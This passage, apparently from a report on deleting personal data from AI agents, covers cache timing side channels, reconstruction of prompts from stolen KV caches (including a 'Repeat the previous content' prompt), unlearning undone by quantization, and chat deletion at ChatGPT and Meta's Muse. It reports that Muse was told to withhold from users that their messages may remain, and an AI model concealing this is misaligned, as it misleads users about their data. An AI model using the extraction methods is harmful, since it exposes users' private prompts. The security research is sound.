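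When memory is cleared also matters. One open-source driver for AMD chips already cleared local memory, but it used a separate kernel, and an attacker's kernel could run just before the clearing kernel.

*Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, describes earlier cases of leftover data in GPUs from several makers and reports that vendors have since patched many of the flaws, usually by clearing memory before reusing it. Clearing memory does not prevent the attack described in *SparLeak* (2026), which targets models that save time by reading only selected parts of their context. On a shared GPU, an observer could infer attributes of a query and recover tokens of the reply from the pattern of these reads, without reading any leftover data.

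Running a model on one's own computer avoids sharing a GPU with strangers, but the software can still leave prompts in main memory. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, had twelve users take turns on one local server and then found 110 copies of prompts from eleven of them. The server had copied the text while parsing and formatting it, then released the memory without overwriting it. After the researchers cleared the KV cache and some other structures, 78 copies remained, still from eleven users. The difficulty is finding every copy, since clearing the KV cache changed response times by less than 0.6 percent.

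### How a fast reply reveals a cached prompt

An agent repeatedly sends the same instructions, tool descriptions and conversation history. With prompt caching, the provider computes the keys and values of this shared opening once and reuses them, since later text does not change them. At OpenAI's usual rates, sending the same opening ten times then costs 2.15 times as much as processing it once, instead of ten times.

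A cached opening also shortens the wait for the first token of the reply. If customers share a cache, an attacker can send a guessed prompt and time the response. A fast reply suggests that someone recently sent a prompt with the same opening. The attacker does not learn who sent it, and the guess has to match from the first token.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers for this in September and October 2024. One account, the "victim", sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. Another account then sent a prompt with the same first 95 percent and a different ending, and the researchers measured the time to the first token. For comparison, they also timed prompts that were entirely new. They collected 250 timings of each kind and compared them with a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between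 two cumulative distributions:

*D* = maxₜ [*F*ₛ(*t*) − *F*ₙ(*t*)]

Here *F*ₛ(*t*) is the share of prompts that received a reply within time *t* when their opening had been sent before, and *F*ₙ(*t*) is the same share for new prompts. Without caching, the two distributions should be the same. The researchers reported caching only if a gap as large as the one they saw would arise by chance in fewer than one in 100 million tests, and they set a stricter limit when they ran several tests on one service.

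They detected caching at eight providers. Seven shared a cache among all their customers: Microsoft's Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected an embedding model, the kind of model an agent might use to index Anna's messages. OpenAI's chat model shared its cache only within each customer organization, as did Anthropic's.

The count of eight is a minimum, because the timing test found no difference for DeepSeek, which cached prompts and reported this in its responses. After the researchers disclosed their results to the providers, at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations or updating their documentation.

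### From confirming a guess to reading a prompt

Detecting a cached prompt is much easier than reconstructing an unknown one. Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect one additional matching token, and after a single wrong token, every later guess fails. Each guess also enters the cache, so a second attempt may be fast only because the first was cached. Gu and colleagues expected attacks to be easier when the prompt's template is known. For example, if an application always begins with the same text and then inserts the user's address, an attacker only has to guess the address.

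According to *CacheSolidarity* (2026), the clarity of the timing signal depends on the length of the shared opening, the size of the model, the load on the system and the hardware. Ibrahim and colleagues could separate cached from uncached openings perfectly on servers they ran themselves, even over a real long-distance connection. Some services state in each response how many tokens came from the cache, which makes timing unnecessary.

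#### Gateways that combine customers

Many developers use models through a gateway, which gives them access to several providers with one account. If the gateway forwards everyone's requests under its own account, the provider treats the gateway's users as a single customer and lets them share a cache.

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested in late 2025 whether OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks shared caches between accounts. None did when accounts connected directly. All three did when accounts connected through the gateway OpenRouter in its default mode, although only 4.8 percent of the test requests to OpenAI found another account's cache entry. The sharing stopped when users supplied their own provider keys.

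*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used four requests to test whether two accounts shared a cache. One account sent a long random prompt, the second sent the same prompt, the first repeated it, and the second sent an unrelated one. If only the two middle requests read from the cache, the accounts were sharing it. The test found sharing in all five open-source gateways examined when customers used a common provider credential. On OpenRouter, it found sharing for 12 of 28 model listings, which carried about a third of the token volume.

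Besides confirming known prompts, they recovered eight consecutive positions of a test prompt on one commercial route. They compared each guess with a control that contained only the attacker's own entries, which overcame the problem of guesses entering the cache. But the recovered text carried only 16 bits of information, or two bits per position, equivalent to a choice among four options. Ordinary text is much harder to guess, because a model's vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens.

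A gateway can't always give each customer a separate account with the provider. Anthropic's direct API isolates caches by workspace, but an organization can have at most 100 workspaces. Sun and colleagues propose adding a label, derived from the customer's identity, that must also match before cached text is reused. If the label comes after the public instructions, customers can share the cached instructions while their private text stays separate. In a simulation with recorded agent requests, this raised costs by 1.7 to 2.5 percent.

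### When someone obtains the cache itself

An attacker who can read the cache directly can recover prompts without timing anything. In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) did this with stolen caches and a copy of the same model, and needed the cache of only one layer. For each position, the attacker runs possible tokens through the copy, compares the resulting keys and values with the stolen ones, and takes the closest match as the token before moving on to the next.

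An attacker who had also measured how close correct and incorrect guesses usually come recovered prompts from five models almost perfectly, with ROUGE-L scores of at least 0.977. Chakraborttii and colleagues averaged at most 0.290 when recovering text from deleted embeddings. The experiments used different texts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a leaked cache is the more serious exposure.

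The attack depends on the attacker having the right model. When the victim used a further-trained version of a model and the attacker had only the original, the score ranged from 0.87 with the first layer's cache to 0.12 with a middle layer's. With a different model, the attack failed. A simpler attack loads the stolen cache into the model and adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content". It scored between 0.29 and 0.69 on the same five models, enough to reveal much of the subject.

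Such theft becomes more plausible when caches leave the GPU. A cache can take up many gigabytes, so providers move some of it to other machines or to storage. DeepSeek announced caching on disk in 2024. An expired entry may remain on the disk, as other deleted files can.

Luo and colleagues report that services almost always store these caches unencrypted because ordinary encryption would slow the services too much. OpenAI's documentation, however, describes storing encrypted keys and values on drives attached to the GPU machines. The researchers propose KV-Cloak, which scrambles the cache with secret matrices and a random reordering. Attempts to reconstruct text from the scrambled cache produced noise, and the scrambling usually slowed the model by less than 1 percent.

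Saved caches also need access controls. Ibrahim and colleagues found that llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, let one logged-in user restore another user's saved conversation state. The attack worked in all 200 trials.

### How long providers keep caches

The lifetimes below come from the current documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, Microsoft and Google Cloud.

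| Service | How long an entry lasts | Who can share it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | At least 30 minutes, or at least 12 hours for a higher price | The same organization |
| OpenAI, earlier models | Usually 5 to 10 minutes without use and at most an hour, or up to 24 hours with extended retention | The same organization |
| Anthropic's direct API | 5 minutes after the last use, or 1 hour for a higher price | The same workspace |
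| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, in-memory caching | Usually 5 to 10 minutes without use, and at most an hour after the last use | The same Azure subscription |
| Claude models on Google Cloud | 5 minutes after the last use | The same organization |

For a customer who connects directly, the risk from strangers now appears low. Before the cache entry expires, an attacker would need access to the same organization's cache, the exact text before the secret and a good guess at the secret. Long instructions offer little protection because many agents' instructions are public. Sun and colleagues collected 17 sets of instructions from three coding agents, all long enough for a provider to cache.

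But retention is getting longer. When OpenAI introduced prompt caching in 2024, it promised to remove every entry within an hour of its last use. For its newest models, it guarantees a minimum lifetime and may keep entries longer. Earlier models that offer both shorter and 24-hour retention default to 24 hours for organizations without a zero-retention agreement. Longer lifetimes suit agents that wait hours for a slow tool or a person's approval, but they also give an attacker more time.

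A cache entry with a five-minute lifetime can last all day, because each use restarts the five minutes. If Anna's agent sends a request every four minutes, the entry with her address stays in the cache for as long as the agent works. Rewriting the conversation without the address creates a new entry, but the old one may remain until it expires.

Isolating caches by organization also doesn't separate the users of one application. Anna's operator probably sends all its users' requests through a single account, and the agent puts the same instructions before each user's messages. Another user who types the same first message as Anna might therefore get a faster reply. OpenAI lets developers assign each user a separate cache key to help prevent users from probing the cache this way. On its newer models, developers can also choose where the cached part of a prompt ends, so the operator could cache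 only the shared instructions. The model would then have to process Anna's messages again with every request.

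## Personal data in model weights

An operator who knows where a summary is can delete it, and a cache entry eventually expires. Anna's address is harder to delete from a model's weights because it isn't stored in a separate location there. Often the weights don't contain it at all, because it would have to be in the training data, and as Xu and colleagues point out, what an agent saves after deployment may never have been used in training.

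The company that provides the model may use customers' conversations to train a later version. The agent's operator may also fine-tune (further train) a model on the agent's history so that it handles similar tasks better. Both first copy the conversations into a training set. If Anna asks for deletion before training starts, the operator only has to remove her messages from that set.

Fine-tuning often leaves the model unchanged and trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights. An operator who trained an adapter on Anna's data alone could remove what it had learned about her by deleting the adapter and its backups. An adapter trained on data from thousands of users mixes their data, as a full model does.

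The mixing comes from the way training works. At each step, the software takes a batch of *b* examples, measures the model's error on them (the loss, *L*), and shifts the weights *w* a little in the direction that reduces the average loss:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *η* · (1/*b*) Σ ∇*L*(*w*ₜ, *x*ᵢ)

Here ∇*L* is the direction in which the loss on example *x*ᵢ rises fastest, and the learning rate *η* sets the size of the shift. Anna's message contributes one term to an average, and every later training step starts from the weights it helped to shift. A running session has the same problem, but replaying ten steps of a conversation takes far less compute than replaying a training run.

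### Retraining on separate shards

Machine unlearning covers methods that try to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the whole model from scratch. The standard is the never-exposed control, a model retrained without the data. Exact unlearning meets this standard by retraining, but tries to retrain as little as possible. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a method called SISA, which divides the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers. To forget a record, the operator retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

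Suppose an operator has a million messages in 20 shards of 50,000, and the cost of training is proportional to the number of messages. Deleting one message then costs 5 percent of a full retraining. Twenty requests handled one at a time cost as much as retraining everything once. Handling them together is cheaper, because some fall in the same shard. If *k* messages are spread at random over *S* shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is

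*S* · (1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*k*)

For 20 messages, this gives 12.8 shards, or 64 percent of the full computation. For 100 messages, the figure is more than 99 percent, so the method saves almost nothing.

Keeping each user's messages in one shard also reduces retraining. If Anna wrote ten of the messages and the operator scattered them at random, removing them would mean retraining about eight shards instead of one.

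The method also requires all 20 models to process every request, and each is trained on only a twentieth of the data. This is a serious drawback with large language models, and Thudi and colleagues say that even the reduced amount of retraining may be too expensive for some. The guarantee also covers only the training that the operator divided into shards. If the operator fine-tuned a model that had already been trained on Anna's address, retraining a shard would not remove the address.

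### Changing the weights directly

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to bring them close to what retraining would have produced. The simplest method, gradient ascent, raises the loss on the unwanted text instead of lowering it as training does, so the model becomes less likely to produce that text.

Used alone, it wrecks the model. In experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, plain gradient ascent brought the score for the unwanted knowledge down to zero, and the score for the knowledge the model should have kept fell to zero as well. Researchers therefore add a term that protects the rest. Gradient difference minimizes

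−*L*(data to forget) + *L*(data to keep)

A variant penalizes the model for departing from its original predictions on the data to keep. Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the part of the formula that handles the data to forget. It lowers the probability of an unwanted answer strongly at first, then more gently as the answer becomes less likely than it was in the original model.

Another approach is to record how each batch changes the weights during training and subtract that change later. This is fast, but subsequent training steps started from weights that already included the change, so subtracting it leaves its indirect effects in place.

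### How rounding brings the text back

Operators routinely quantize model weights, storing them with fewer bits to save memory. Zhang and colleagues found that quantization can undo approximate unlearning. They applied several unlearning methods to models that had learned the Harry Potter novels and scored, from 0 to 100, how closely each model's continuation of a passage matched the original text.

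| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | Not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, keeping original predictions elsewhere | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on data to keep | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| NPO, keeping original predictions elsewhere | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| NPO, with training on data to keep | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

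At full precision, the model in the third row was almost indistinguishable from one that had never seen the novels, but at 4 bits it was much closer to the original model. Across the methods that protect other knowledge, rounding to 4 bits raised the average share of what the models retained of the material they should have forgotten from 21 percent to 83 percent.

The explanation is simple arithmetic. Rounding to *N* bits replaces each weight with the nearest multiple of a step size Δ:

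*Q*(*w*) = Δ · round(*w*/Δ), where Δ = max|*w*| / 2^(*N*−1)

If the largest weight in a group is 200, the rounding step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moved a weight from 5 to 8. At 4 bits, both values round to 0, and the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to about 4.7 and 7.8, and most of the change survives. Unlearning methods keep their changes small to avoid damaging the rest of the model, so many of the changes don't survive coarse rounding.

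Zhang and colleagues tried making larger changes to only the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. This cut the 4-bit score in the third row from 75.6 to 16.4. But the method was very sensitive to its settings. Combined with another version of gradient ascent, it reduced the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2.

#### Later attempts to make forgetting last

Newer methods withstand rounding better. *MASC*, the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), kept memorization low after 4-bit rounding on the same news and book benchmark. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports a large gain in robustness from perturbing only about 0.1 percent of the parameters. The problem persists, however, in the method in *TULIP* (September 2026), which withstood 8-bit rounding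 but weakened at 4 bits, probably because its changes were too localized to survive.

How the operator stores the model can also affect whether forgotten data stays forgotten. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, simulated 4-bit rounding of adapters. After unlearning by gradient ascent, rounding raised accuracy on the forgotten questions from 2.8 to 26.2 percent. The effect did not appear when they merged the adapter into the model before rounding to a 4-bit format. Their remedy prevented the recovery but left accuracy at 4.5 percent on the questions the model should still answer, compared with 52 percent for ordinary gradient ascent.

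Khan and Sohel's results don't support their further conclusion that 8-bit rounding is harmless. The models from every unlearning method scored zero at 8 bits, including several that had forgotten nothing and still answered about 60 percent of the questions at full precision. Harmless rounding would have left those scores near 60 percent. The simulated rounding may have broken the adapters.

Further training is a harder test than rounding. In *RepSelect* (2026), rounding and fine-tuning on unrelated text recovered almost nothing that the proposed method had removed. The strongest attack on every method in the comparison was fine-tuning on material related to what the model was supposed to have forgotten. This matters for an agent whose operator regularly fine-tunes it on new history, because Anna's later conversations may be such material.

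Further training can teach a model the deleted material again, which would look like recovery. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, therefore gives the same amount of further training to a model trained only on the retained data. If both models learn equally fast, the attack has not revealed leftover knowledge. When the attack rounds the weights instead, the benchmark counts a rise in correct answers as recovery only if accuracy on matched control questions did not change by a similar amount.

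### From weights to memory and back

In an agent, removed data can also return without any attack. For example, an operator may fine-tune a model on Anna's conversations and later delete her address from the agent's memory. The next time she asks for a taxi, the model may produce the address from its weights, and the application saves the reply as a new memory. The address can also return to the weights from memory. If the operator removes it only from the weights, the agent retrieves it from memory and uses it in new conversations, and the next round of fine-tuning puts it back into the weights.

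*Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this backflow and proposes a method that cleans both places, starting with the memory. The system adds the memories to be deleted to a blocklist, which it checks at every retrieval. It then uses a graph to trace which summaries, reflections and other items came from those memories. It deletes items with no other source, marks reflections as outdated, and keeps items that other memories still support. Finally, it deletes the memories and their embeddings, and rebuilds the vector index once the blocklist exceeds 100 entries.

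The paper's formal definition requires removing everything derived from the deleted memories, but the procedure it describes removes less. Like *Stashbird*'s rule, the procedure can leave Anna's address in a summary that also draws on a message she kept.

Only then does the method update the weights, so that the training does not draw on memories that still contain the data. It uses a second model with random weights, which has learned nothing and whose predictions are therefore close to guesses. The training minimizes

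*L*(data to keep) + *λT*² · KL(*p* ‖ *p*₀)

KL measures how far the model's predictions *p* on the data to forget are from the random model's predictions *p*₀. The factor *λ* weights forgetting against keeping, and *T* smooths the predictions. This method aims to make the model uncertain, whereas gradient ascent tends to make it confidently wrong.

The researchers tested this on a medical model with 8 billion parameters and a memory of 2,000 entries, using 100 exam questions as the data to forget. Besides accuracy, they measured how well an attacker could tell from the model's loss whether a question had been in the training data. A score of 0.5 means the attacker does no better than chance, and 1 means the attacker is always right.

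| What the researchers cleaned | Correct on questions to forget | Correct on new test questions | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Memory only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

Cleaning both the weights and the memory worked best, but cleaning the weights accounted for most of the effect. In a separate measurement of memory cleaning, accuracy on the questions to be forgotten fell from 78 to 14 percent, while accuracy on the retained questions rose from 54 to 56 percent. After a deletion in a simulated session, the agent no longer retrieved any of the deleted entries.

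Exam questions are a poor substitute for personal data such as an address, because a model can often use general medical knowledge to answer a question it has never seen. An agent that had never seen the forgotten questions should therefore do about as well on them as on new ones. The cleaned agent scored almost 20 points lower on the forgotten questions than on new ones, so it did not behave like an agent that had never seen them.

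The experiments also don't establish how often backflow happens. Wang and colleagues support it with a case study, and Xu and colleagues found no test in which researchers let the agent keep changing after the deletion and then checked it again. The loop is plausible, and *AfterDeleteBench* has shown that agents save secrets again after revealing them, but nobody has measured it over repeated rounds of fine-tuning.

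### Weights, memory and search tools

A third place to check is any data an agent can reach through its tools. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AUBench, which tests all three places separately using 200 invented authors and 4,000 questions about them. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on all the authors, then used gradient difference, its variant that preserves original predictions (called KL here), or NPO to remove ten of them. They tested each model alone, with a Mem0 memory, with a search tool over local author profiles, and with both.

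The scores below measure how many words a reply shares with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. In each cell, the first number is for the ten authors the model was supposed to forget, and the second is for the other authors.

| Model and method | Weights alone | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before unlearning | 49.8 / 50.2 | – | – | – |
| Llama, gradient difference | 43.5 / 48.7 | 44.7 / 69.7 | 16.4 / 24.8 | 18.8 / 26.1 |
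| Llama, KL | 47.9 / 50.4 | 45.9 / 71.2 | 16.9 / 24.8 | 19.1 / 28.5 |
| Llama, NPO | 27.0 / 34.4 | 32.1 / 46.9 | 14.5 / 15.2 | 15.8 / 23.3 |
| Qwen, before unlearning | 43.6 / 43.4 | – | – | – |
| Qwen, gradient difference | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
| Qwen, KL | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
| Qwen, NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

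When the weights were tested alone, the unlearning methods that made the model forget the most also damaged it the most. Adding memory raised the score for the forgotten authors in five of six cases, and Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore answers that unlearning had removed from the weights. But they also state that the released memory and search profiles held no record of those authors, in which case the memory had no information about them to restore.

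Two other explanations are possible. The model may pick up the wording of the expected answers from notes about other authors, which raises a score based on shared words. Or the notes may trigger recall of knowledge that was still in the weights. One example weakly suggests the second explanation. The correct answer to a question about the invented author Raven Marais includes a lawyer father and a zoologist mother. After NPO, Qwen left out both professions without memory but mentioned the zoologist with memory. The weights may still have held this detail, or it may have come from a note about someone else. A control model never exposed to the data would help to decide. Lin and colleagues describe such a control but do not include it in their main results.

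The control would also help interpret a score of 20. Without memory, Qwen's reply about Marais described a childhood split between city and countryside. The answer was unrelated to the correct one but scored 22.5, slightly above the average for each of the three unlearned Qwen models. Some of the score these models still get may therefore come from invented answers that happen to share common words with the correct ones.

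After unlearning, the models usually replaced the missing facts with made-up ones and rarely refused to answer. A made-up fact can be worse than a missing one when an agent acts on it. If Anna's operator removed her address this way, the agent might send the taxi to a made-up address and then save it as hers.

The search results don't show whether tools bring back forgotten data, because the profiles contained nothing about the forgotten authors. Search lowered the average score for the retained authors too, from 34.9 to 17.3. Qwen gave empty answers to between 24 and 58 percent of the questions about forgotten authors. Low scores here therefore reflect the agent's failure to work properly at least as much as forgetting.

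The benchmark gives a good reason to test the whole agent. Among the Qwen models, KL scored lowest on questions about the forgotten authors when the model was tested alone and highest when the complete agent was tested. The KL agent used its search tool for only 0.5 percent of those questions, so the difference came almost entirely from having the memory and from how the model behaved with a tool available.

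### Why the weights cannot prove a deletion

Suppose the operator tells Anna that it has removed her data and gives an auditor the new weights. According to Thudi and colleagues, the auditor cannot confirm the claim by inspecting the weights, because training with or without her data can produce the same ones.

The reason is that different batches can have nearly the same average, just as 4 and 6 have the same average as 3 and 7. A batch that contains Anna's message can therefore shift the weights almost exactly as much as one that doesn't. Thudi and colleagues prove that such substitutes become easier to find as batches grow. They also found some for a small network that reads handwritten digits. For training steps that had used a particular image, they tried many random batches without it and kept the one that best reproduced each step. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights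 differed from the recorded ones by only about 10⁻⁶.

An auditor could ask for the training log, which lists the batches and the weights after each step, and repeat some of the steps. The auditor has to allow for small differences from the logged weights, because computers may add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. A dishonest operator could exploit this allowance by replacing every batch in the log that contained Anna's message and claiming to have retrained, without having changed any weights.

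Later work makes this fraud look harder to commit. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared forged steps with honest repetitions. The errors in the forged steps were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who allows only for normal rounding differences would catch them. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves under certain assumptions that very few data points can imitate a given one, and that finding one by chance is extremely unlikely. Both results help an auditor who has a log, but not someone who has only the weights.

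#### What a controller can show

The best evidence that a model doesn't contain someone's data is that the data never entered training. A controller whose provenance record covers its training sets can show which conversations went into which model, and can leave Anna's out of the next one.

If personal data entered the weights, the controller can prove that it followed a suitable procedure. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes a protocol in which the server first proves cryptographically that it trained the model on a certain dataset. After a deletion request, it proves that it ran the unlearning method correctly and that the new dataset doesn't contain the record. The protocol worked for regression models and neural networks. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone verify a statement without seeing the data behind it, and adds defenses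 against two known ways of forging training steps.

Such a proof covers only the record that Anna named. If the new dataset still contains a summary with her address, the model can learn the address again even though the proof is valid. The proof also doesn't show that the procedure removes all the knowledge, since a correctly executed gradient method may still leave some that rounding the weights brings back.

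A controller that uses an approximate unlearning method therefore also needs test results. It can compare the model with one that was never trained on the data, using the version with rounded weights that customers use, and repeat the comparison after further fine-tuning. Passing these tests is evidence only about the attacks the controller tried, and a better attack may still succeed.

Anyone who kept a copy of the weights from before the removal still has the model that learned Anna's address. Xu and colleagues cite work showing that comparing the two versions can expose what the operator removed. Deleting the whole model, as regulators have sometimes ordered, does not remove copies that others have already downloaded.

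## Deleted chatbot conversations and the court order to keep them

Most people use AI through a consumer assistant such as ChatGPT, where they can press delete but have only the company's description of what deletion does. Even a company that deletes everything on schedule may have to stop if a court orders it to preserve evidence, as happened to OpenAI in 2025.

### What ChatGPT's delete buttons remove

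If Anna plans her trip in ChatGPT, her address may end up in the chat, in a saved memory, and in the memory summary, which is an overview of what ChatGPT may use to personalize its replies. Each has its own controls. The table follows two OpenAI help pages, *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* and *Memory in ChatGPT*.

| What Anna does | What OpenAI deletes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
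| Deletes the chat | The chat, which leaves her history at once and OpenAI's systems within 30 days | A saved memory made from the chat |
| Archives the chat | Nothing | The chat |
| Deletes the saved memory | The memory, though OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days | Mentions of the address in past chats |
| Chooses "Delete and turn off memory" in the memory summary | The remembered information shown in the summary | Past chats |
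| Chooses "Don't mention this again" | Nothing | The chat, file or email that contains the address |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | What ChatGPT remembered from past chats, within 30 days | The chats and any saved memories |

"Don't mention this again" tells ChatGPT not to bring something up, and OpenAI tells users that it does not delete the source. The summary control is easier to misunderstand because it removes what the summary shows, but the summary may omit details that ChatGPT can still use. If Anna keeps the chat and later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may also create a new memory from it.

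To remove the address completely, Anna has to do deletion by provenance by hand. She has to delete the saved memory and the chat, then check the summary, her archived chats, her stored files and any connected apps. ChatGPT can help by listing a reply's sources, such as a past chat, below it, but OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete.

The 30-day limit for chats has two exceptions. OpenAI may keep a chat longer for security or legal reasons, and it does not promise to delete one it has already de-identified and separated from the user's account. Anna can't tell from her chat history whether either exception applies.

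A temporary ChatGPT chat stays out of the user's history and creates no memories, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days. According to the news digest Tokenfeed, Google keeps temporary Gemini chats for up to 72 hours, and Anthropic stores Claude's incognito chats for at least 30 days. The Claude figure is a minimum, not a maximum like the others, so it doesn't show how long Anthropic keeps a typical incognito chat.

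### Asking Meta's Muse to forget

In September 2026, Meta released Muse, a personal agent that can read a user's email and messages. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud. Meta promised in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that people can always tell the agent to "forget" specific things it has learned.

The following month, TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reported on the agent's internal instructions, which users can open in Muse's file browser. Every hour, Muse updates its notes on the user and the people the user has mentioned, including people who don't use Muse. Asking it to forget something may not erase the message that contained it. The instructions also include the line "Do not tell the user that their original messages may remain visible".

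Meta did not dispute TIME's account of how Muse builds these notes. A spokesperson said each person controls how much access Muse gets and "can always tell it to 'forget' specific things". TIME does not quote a separate reply about the instruction to keep quiet.

A later press release from the research institute Mila, *Your AI agent remembers. Can you trust it?* (WebWire), gives a different version. It announces two tools for documenting and testing agent memory, and mentions an investigation which found that a personal agent's "Forget" hides messages from the user without erasing them. The release names neither the agent nor the publication. It probably refers to TIME's article, which appeared around the same time, but TIME reported that the messages may stay *visible*. Anna could at least notice a visible message with her address, but she would have no such clue if the agent had hidden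 it.

ChatGPT also leaves past chats in place when a user deletes a saved memory, but OpenAI explains this to users, while Meta instructed its agent not to. The BEMULA tests showed that an agent's confirmation that it has forgotten something is poor evidence that it has. The confirmation is even weaker evidence when the developer has told the agent what to leave out.

Muse might also restore the information to its notes from the remaining message, since it keeps updating them from what it has read. TIME does not report whether this happens. It does report that Muse agents send Meta general lessons from their conversations, such as when reminders work best, after removing names and other identifying details. A request to forget may not remove a lesson already sent to Meta.

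Meta plans to offer a version in which only the user holds the encryption key. Destroying that key would make everything on the virtual machine unreadable, including any message that "forget" had missed.

### Deleted chats in a phone's memory

Anna could avoid the company's servers by running a small model on her phone, but a chat she deletes there can remain in the phone's working memory. *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics* presents ORISA, a tool that Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues built at Georgia Tech to help criminal investigators recover such chats from Android phones.

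While a chat is open, the app keeps the chat's tokens in memory as a list of numbers, along with the KV cache. Deleting the chat discards the app's reference to the cache but does not overwrite the contents, much as deleting a file leaves its blocks on a disk. The researchers first noticed this in Iris, an app advertised as privacy-focused, which kept no chat logs on disk. After five turns, its cache had grown to 19.5 megabytes, and all the values were still in memory after the researchers deleted the chat.

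ORISA searches the app's memory for long runs of numbers that are valid tokens and have matching position records. It uses the vocabulary in the model file to turn these tokens back into the exact words of the conversation. It then looks for a block of memory with the size and layout of a KV cache and checks each entry against the recovered tokens.

The researchers tested ten apps with three small models. They ran each model with a context window (the amount of text the model can use at once) of 256 tokens and then 512. In each of the 60 sessions, they typed made-up project notes, such as a code name and a PIN, until the conversation exceeded 1,024 tokens and much of it no longer fit in the window. They then deleted the chat and copied the app's memory.

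ORISA recovered every token that had still been in the window and, on average, 38 percent of the older ones. Together, these made up about 58 percent of an average conversation. It also recovered all of the cache for the text in the window and 33 percent of the cache for the older text. (The paper's abstract gives 32.6 percent for the older tokens and 38.6 percent for the older cache, but in the detailed results the first figure is the average for the cache and the second is the cache figure for a single app.)

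An investigator can use the recovered cache to continue the deleted conversation. The researchers loaded the cache into a new session of the same model with a larger context window and asked the model to list the project notes. It correctly listed 46 on average, about half of the 94 that the researchers had typed in. The paper describes this as 169.6 percent of the original session's knowledge because only 27 notes had still been in the original window.

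#### Whether the restored chat is good evidence

In a separate test, Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues asked 30 original sessions and their restored copies the same 450 questions in total. The originals and the copies gave the same number of correct and incorrect answers, and the researchers conclude that investigators can treat a restored session's answers as credible evidence.

The match shows that the copies are faithful, but the original models' answers were sometimes made up. Of the 450 questions, 150 asked about facts that nobody had mentioned, and the models gave made-up answers to 26 of them. One answer included a client passphrase that did not exist. An investigator who asked a restored session about a suspect's plans could likewise get a made-up plan. The recovered text is much better evidence, because it contains what the user and the model wrote. The researchers also warn that an investigator's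 questions can influence the answers.

For the attack to work, the app must still be running when the investigator gets the phone, and the investigator needs a level of memory access that ordinary apps don't have. A new conversation can overwrite the old one. Restarting the phone should clear its working memory, although the researchers did not test this. The results don't apply to ChatGPT, whose models run on OpenAI's servers.

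### The order to keep what users deleted

A court can order a company to keep or hand over chats stored on its servers. The New York Times and other news organizations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in a federal court in New York. They argue that some of ChatGPT's replies infringe their copyrights, and they wanted the output logs, OpenAI's records of the replies, as evidence. OpenAI was still deleting some of these logs, partly because users had asked it to.

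Magistrate judge Ona T. Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on, and to store it separately (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order*, Wang, 2025). The order covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws might require it to delete.

OpenAI told its customers that the order affected ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, as well as developers who used its API without a zero-retention agreement. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu, the version for universities. People with affected accounts could still remove a chat from their screen, but OpenAI could not erase its own copy.

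OpenAI objected that the order disregarded users' privacy on the basis of the plaintiffs' "unsupported speculation". The company also argued that the conversations it had deleted could add little because they were few compared with the tens of billions it was already keeping, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.16.25 Order* (2025).

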